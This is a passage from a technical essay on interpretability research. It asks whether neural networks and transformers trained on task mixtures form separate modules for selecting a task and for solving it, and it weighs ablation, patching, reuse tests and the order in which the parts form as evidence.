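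1. Location: researchers can identify the components, or the directions in the activations, that work out whether the operator is AND or XOR.
2. Damage: removing them makes the network apply the wrong operator, but it still computes XOR correctly once something else supplies the task.
3. Redirection: patching their output from an XOR prompt into an AND prompt makes the network apply XOR to the new query.
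4. Reuse: a new solver, for example one that gives the result as a decimal number, can learn to use their output while the selector's weights stay frozen.

The damage test is one half of a double dissociation, the standard evidence for modules in studies of brain injury. The other half would be to show that the network still recognises XOR prompts after its XOR solver is damaged. Researchers could check this by passing the selector's output to an intact copy of the solvers.

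Even a full double dissociation can appear in a network without separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network by Plaut (1995) that learned to map words' spelling to their meaning. Damage to its feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, while damage to its recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete ones. The network had no module for either kind of word, but concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of the recurrent connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to ordinary variation in performance. If researchers damage enough copies of a network, a few will do much worse on one task than on the other. A control with random removals therefore has to show the full range of effects, not just the average.

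The location test can also miss a module, if researchers look only at single neurons or heads. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for a matrix Q that splits the activations h into a block for each of two tasks and a remainder:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

They trained Q so that each block was enough to solve its own task. They then set one block to zero, transformed the result back with Q⁻¹ and measured accuracy on both tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In the other, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The table gives an index of double dissociation, which is higher when removing each block lowers accuracy on its own task but not on the other. Softplus and tanh are functions that determine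 how a neuron responds to its input.

| How the search could divide the activations | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a division by directions separated the tasks well, while no division by neurons did. A selector could similarly occupy a few directions that involve every neuron in a layer. However, Saha and colleagues separated two tasks from each other and did not test whether choosing a task can be separated from executing it. Because the search for directions is so flexible, it also needs a control, such as the same search on an untrained network.

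Divisions in a network's structure are also weak evidence that selection is a separate module. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how separate the parts of a simple network were and found that only extreme structural separation made the parts function separately. A transformer's division into heads and layers therefore does not guarantee that separate parts select and solve tasks.

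### A partial dissociation in language models

Something close to the damage test exists for pretrained models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that recognise which labels a prompt uses and heads that pick the right one. They scored each head by how much of its output at the end of the prompt lies in the space spanned by the labels' rows in the output matrix, and called the high scorers task-recognition heads. Task-learning heads were those whose output within that space most favoured the correct label.

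In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3 per cent of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were among the prompt's labels from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent. Removing the same number of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent but reduced that share by only about 10 per cent. The model could evidently lose much of its ability to choose the right label and still usually answer with one of the prompt's labels.

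A head can recognise a task's labels without selecting the task. All six bit-string operators produce answers made of 0s and 1s, so a head could recognise those labels perfectly and carry no information about the operator. Part of the result also follows from how Yang, Cho and Inoue chose the heads, since removing the heads that write most strongly towards the labels should make the model output labels less often. The task-recognition heads were in deeper layers than the task-learning heads, the reverse of the order expected if a selector fed solvers in later layers.

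The evidence on reuse is mixed. Task-recognition heads overlapped across seven datasets more than task-learning heads did, as one would expect of a shared component. But removing the task-recognition heads had little effect when the prompts replaced the usual label words with arbitrary ones, so these heads may serve many datasets only when the labels are familiar words.

### Three hypotheses

A network that selects tasks well at the end of training may have an independent selector, which identifies the task from the prompt without relying on the solvers. In the bit-string mixture, such a selector might use the proportion of 1s in the results.

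Another possibility is arbitration among existing solvers. The network applies every operator to the worked examples and lets the one with the fewest errors answer the query. For the pair 10100 and 01010 with the result 11110, AND would have given 00000, which is wrong in four places, while OR and XOR fit exactly. Bayes' rule has the same form:

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) · Π_i p(y_i | x_i, z)

The factors p(y_i | x_i, z) are the solvers' predictions for the examples. If the network selects a task using these predictions, damaging its XOR table ruins both its XOR answers and its ability to recognise XOR.

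Finally, the selector and solvers may have shaped each other, with each improving only as the other did. The three hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Order | Ablation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selector | Often selector first; its timing does not depend on the solvers | Removing it spares the solvers; removing a solver spares recognition of its task | Its output redirects the network and can direct a solver added later |
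| Arbitration among existing solvers | Solvers first | Removing the arbiter blends the solvers' answers; removing a solver also harms recognition of its task | Changing the solvers' scores changes which one answers; a task without a solver cannot win |
| Parts that shaped each other | Together, or with a short lag either way | Removing one early in training hinders the other; removal at the end may or may not show a clean division | Works within one network but may fail between separately trained ones |

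The last hypothesis overlaps with the first in a finished network, because a selector that developed alongside its solvers may still end up separate from them.

A transformer component cannot use results that later layers have yet to compute, which limits where arbitration can happen. In the recall circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, the second attention head forms the task vector before the second MLP recalls the chain's probabilities. Damage to that MLP cannot change the task vector, so the head is not arbitrating among the answers stored there. The selector still needs some knowledge of the chains, because it can tell them apart only if the first MLP's vector for a pair of states reflects which chains make that pair likely. The network may therefore store some of the same knowledge twice, once to recognise a chain and once to predict from it.

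### What follows from each order

If a selector works before any task-specific solver does, it cannot have been choosing among those solvers, which counts heavily against arbitration, at least as an account of how selection began. The selector must also have learned from something other than the mature solvers. Kim and colleagues' regression mixtures show how this can happen. Their network used the task family to predict each family's average function long before it could estimate individual functions.

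A probe alone cannot support this inference, because it may detect something the network does not use, such as the number of 1s in the examples. Even a signal the network does use may not be part of its final selector. With few chains, Gibson and colleagues' network rebuilt its selector when it moved from single states to pairs. Comparing an early onset with a clean selector at the end of training would therefore combine facts about two different circuits.

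When the selector and solvers appear together, each may have needed the other, which is how Han and colleagues interpret their sparse-regression results. A shared prerequisite could also produce this timing, and widely spaced checkpoints could hide a gap between the two.

Even if the dependence is real, it reveals little about modularity. In the toy model with three parameters, the selector g and the difference d between the solvers grow in step, yet they are separate parameters. Setting g to zero leaves d unchanged, reversing the task sign switches the answer, and the output of g could also control a new solver. The model therefore passes all four tests, even though its parts depended very strongly on each other during training.

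If the solvers form first, they can form without a mature selector, which makes arbitration much more plausible. But a selector that forms late can still be a separate module. In the mixture-of-experts model of Chen and colleagues, the router forms last, though it is a separate component by design. It learns from the experts' success, but once trained it selects an expert based on a signal in the input, without using the experts' answers.

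### How far the order shifts the odds

Bayes' rule can show roughly how strongly an observed order supports one hypothesis over another. The probabilities below are invented, but they reflect the predictions above. Each row gives the probability of each order if that row's hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Selector first | Together | Solvers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selector | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
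| Arbitration | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Parts that shaped each other | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If all three hypotheses start equally likely, seeing the selector form first raises the probability of the independent-selector hypothesis from 33 to 63 per cent. Seeing the solvers form first raises the probability of arbitration to 60 per cent, and seeing both form together raises that of mutual shaping to 50 per cent. Each result still leaves a large chance that another hypothesis is right.

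Measurement problems shrink them further. Suppose the checkpoints are so coarse that half of all real lags look like simultaneous onsets. Selection and the solvers then have a 65 per cent chance of appearing together under either an independent selector or arbitration, and an 80 per cent chance under mutual shaping. Seeing them appear together now raises the probability of mutual shaping to 38 per cent, barely above where it started.

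An experiment on the finished network can distinguish the hypotheses better than the order of formation can. If damaging a solver harmed recognition of its task nine times in ten under arbitration, but only one time in ten with an independent selector, then observing that harm would favour arbitration nine to one. Seeing the solvers form first favours it only three to one. Even an order that proved mutual shaping would not show whether the parts ended up separate, because mutual shaping allows both outcomes.

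### What head pruning found

Han and colleagues also found some structural evidence in the small transformers they used for their timing results. They removed attention heads one at a time and measured how much the squared error changed on 100 random sequences per task. In the network trained on four sparsity patterns, different heads mattered for different patterns, including two heads in layer 4 that each mattered for a different pattern.

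In the network trained on several families of regression, the same heads mattered for all three families it learned (linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU). Han and colleagues' main text also reports that the families' activations overlapped heavily, but their appendix contradicts this. If one algorithm does handle all three families, as they concluded, there may be nothing to select, so a study of when a selector forms in this network may be looking for something that training didn't need to produce.

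The comparison is weaker because, according to a caption, removing any single head from the mixed-family network had minimal impact. The effects of removing the shared heads may therefore be only slightly larger than those of removing other heads. Removing heads one at a time would also miss family-specific heads that duplicate each other.

The results also do not show whether the pattern-specific heads in the sparse network select the task or solve it. If layers in the head labels are numbered from zero, as in some of the paper's other plots, layer 4 is the fifth layer, where activations for the four patterns first separate clearly. A head there might matter for one pattern because it helps to recognise that pattern. Removing it would raise the error as much as removing a solver would.

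The damage test could distinguish the two. Researchers would remove the head and patch in the pattern's average activation after the fifth layer. If the error returned to normal, the head had helped select the pattern and the solver was intact. If the error stayed high, the later layers needed something else from the head. The patch itself should not confuse the result, because patching in a pattern's own average does no harm in the intact network.

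### What limits the number of recalled tasks

Gibson and colleagues built a model with only the parts their recall circuit needs. It has no attention heads. One MLP receives neighbouring pairs of states directly, the model averages that MLP's output vectors into a task vector, and a second MLP combines this vector with the current state to predict the next state.

For each design, they searched for the largest number of chains at which recalling stored probabilities still gives a lower training loss than the ideal strategy of counting which states follow which. This number measures how many tasks the model can usefully recall.

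| Change to the model | Effect on the number of chains |
|---|---|
| Longer task vector, up to about 100 numbers | Grows roughly exponentially |
| One hidden layer fewer in MLP2 | Falls tenfold |
| Two hidden layers in MLP1 instead of one | Hardly changes |

A task vector of about 100 numbers could hold a chain's full transition table. The results suggest that encoding the evidence about a chain is easy, while representing many chains and turning the task vector into the right probabilities is hard. Enlarging the encoder does not help when the decoder is the bottleneck. This supports treating encoding and decoding as different jobs, but Gibson and colleagues built that division into the model, so the results cannot show that an ordinary transformer would develop it.

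The same model shows that reuse depends on the training data. When trained on few chains, it learned to distinguish the stored chains but did poorly on new ones, even when its task vector had room for a full transition table. When trained on very many chains with a vector that large, its second MLP learned to read transition statistics from the vector, and the model predicted new chains nearly as well as the ideal counting strategy. So the same architecture can learn either to select among known tasks or to describe the process that generated the sequence.

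A selector of known tasks might still pass the reuse test, because that test adds a new solver but keeps the same tasks. To apply it here, researchers could freeze the encoder and train a new decoder to predict the state two steps ahead. The chain's identity and the current state are enough for this prediction. If the new decoder learned quickly, the task vector would be useful beyond the computation it formed alongside.

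### Reuse of parts between strategies

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) gives reason to doubt that parts are usually this reusable. It defined a module as the subset of weights a network needs for a particular operation, and found that the modules in typical networks do not tend to encourage compositional solutions. A network can contain a part for an operation and still not use it everywhere the operation would help.

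A transformer can nonetheless reuse much of one strategy when it moves to another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* used two-layer networks and prompts like those in the clamping experiments, with two labelled images and a third to label, but each class kept its label throughout training. The network first matched the third image to a labelled one and copied that image's label. Later it retrieved the class's label from its weights, but it still had to find that label in the prompt to copy it.

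Exchanging weights between checkpoints showed that the change took place mainly in the first layer. When the researchers put the final checkpoint's second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except during the initial plateau. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint's weights, behaviour stayed nearly constant from that point on. The second layer continued to find and copy labels, while heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

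The shared layer also helped the earlier strategy to form. On data that only matching could solve, a new network learned slowly on its own but quickly when given the second layer from the end of the normal run. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier strategy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with layers from a run that could learn only the later one. These layers helped if they came from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. With layers from before or after that window, the network did not learn to match images at all. A part can therefore be reusable midway through training but too specialised by the end, so testing only the final checkpoint could miss that it was ever reusable.

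The researchers reproduced the main pattern by adding a fourth vector, d, to the three-vector model from the clamping experiments:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Each product combines every entry of one vector with every entry of the others, and stars again mark targets. Both strategies need b and c, but the early one also needs a, while the later one needs d. The constant μ makes the later strategy better in the long run, and α penalises having a and d together. The later strategy forms more slowly because d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each. In simulations, the early strategy formed and then faded as d grew.

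In the transformer, matching became dominant before recall, but it formed more easily when the network could also learn to recall. The order alone doesn't reveal this dependence, because the strategy that helped took over later. Neither strategy chooses among tasks, but an early selector could similarly form quickly because it shares layers with solvers whose effect on the answers shows up only later.
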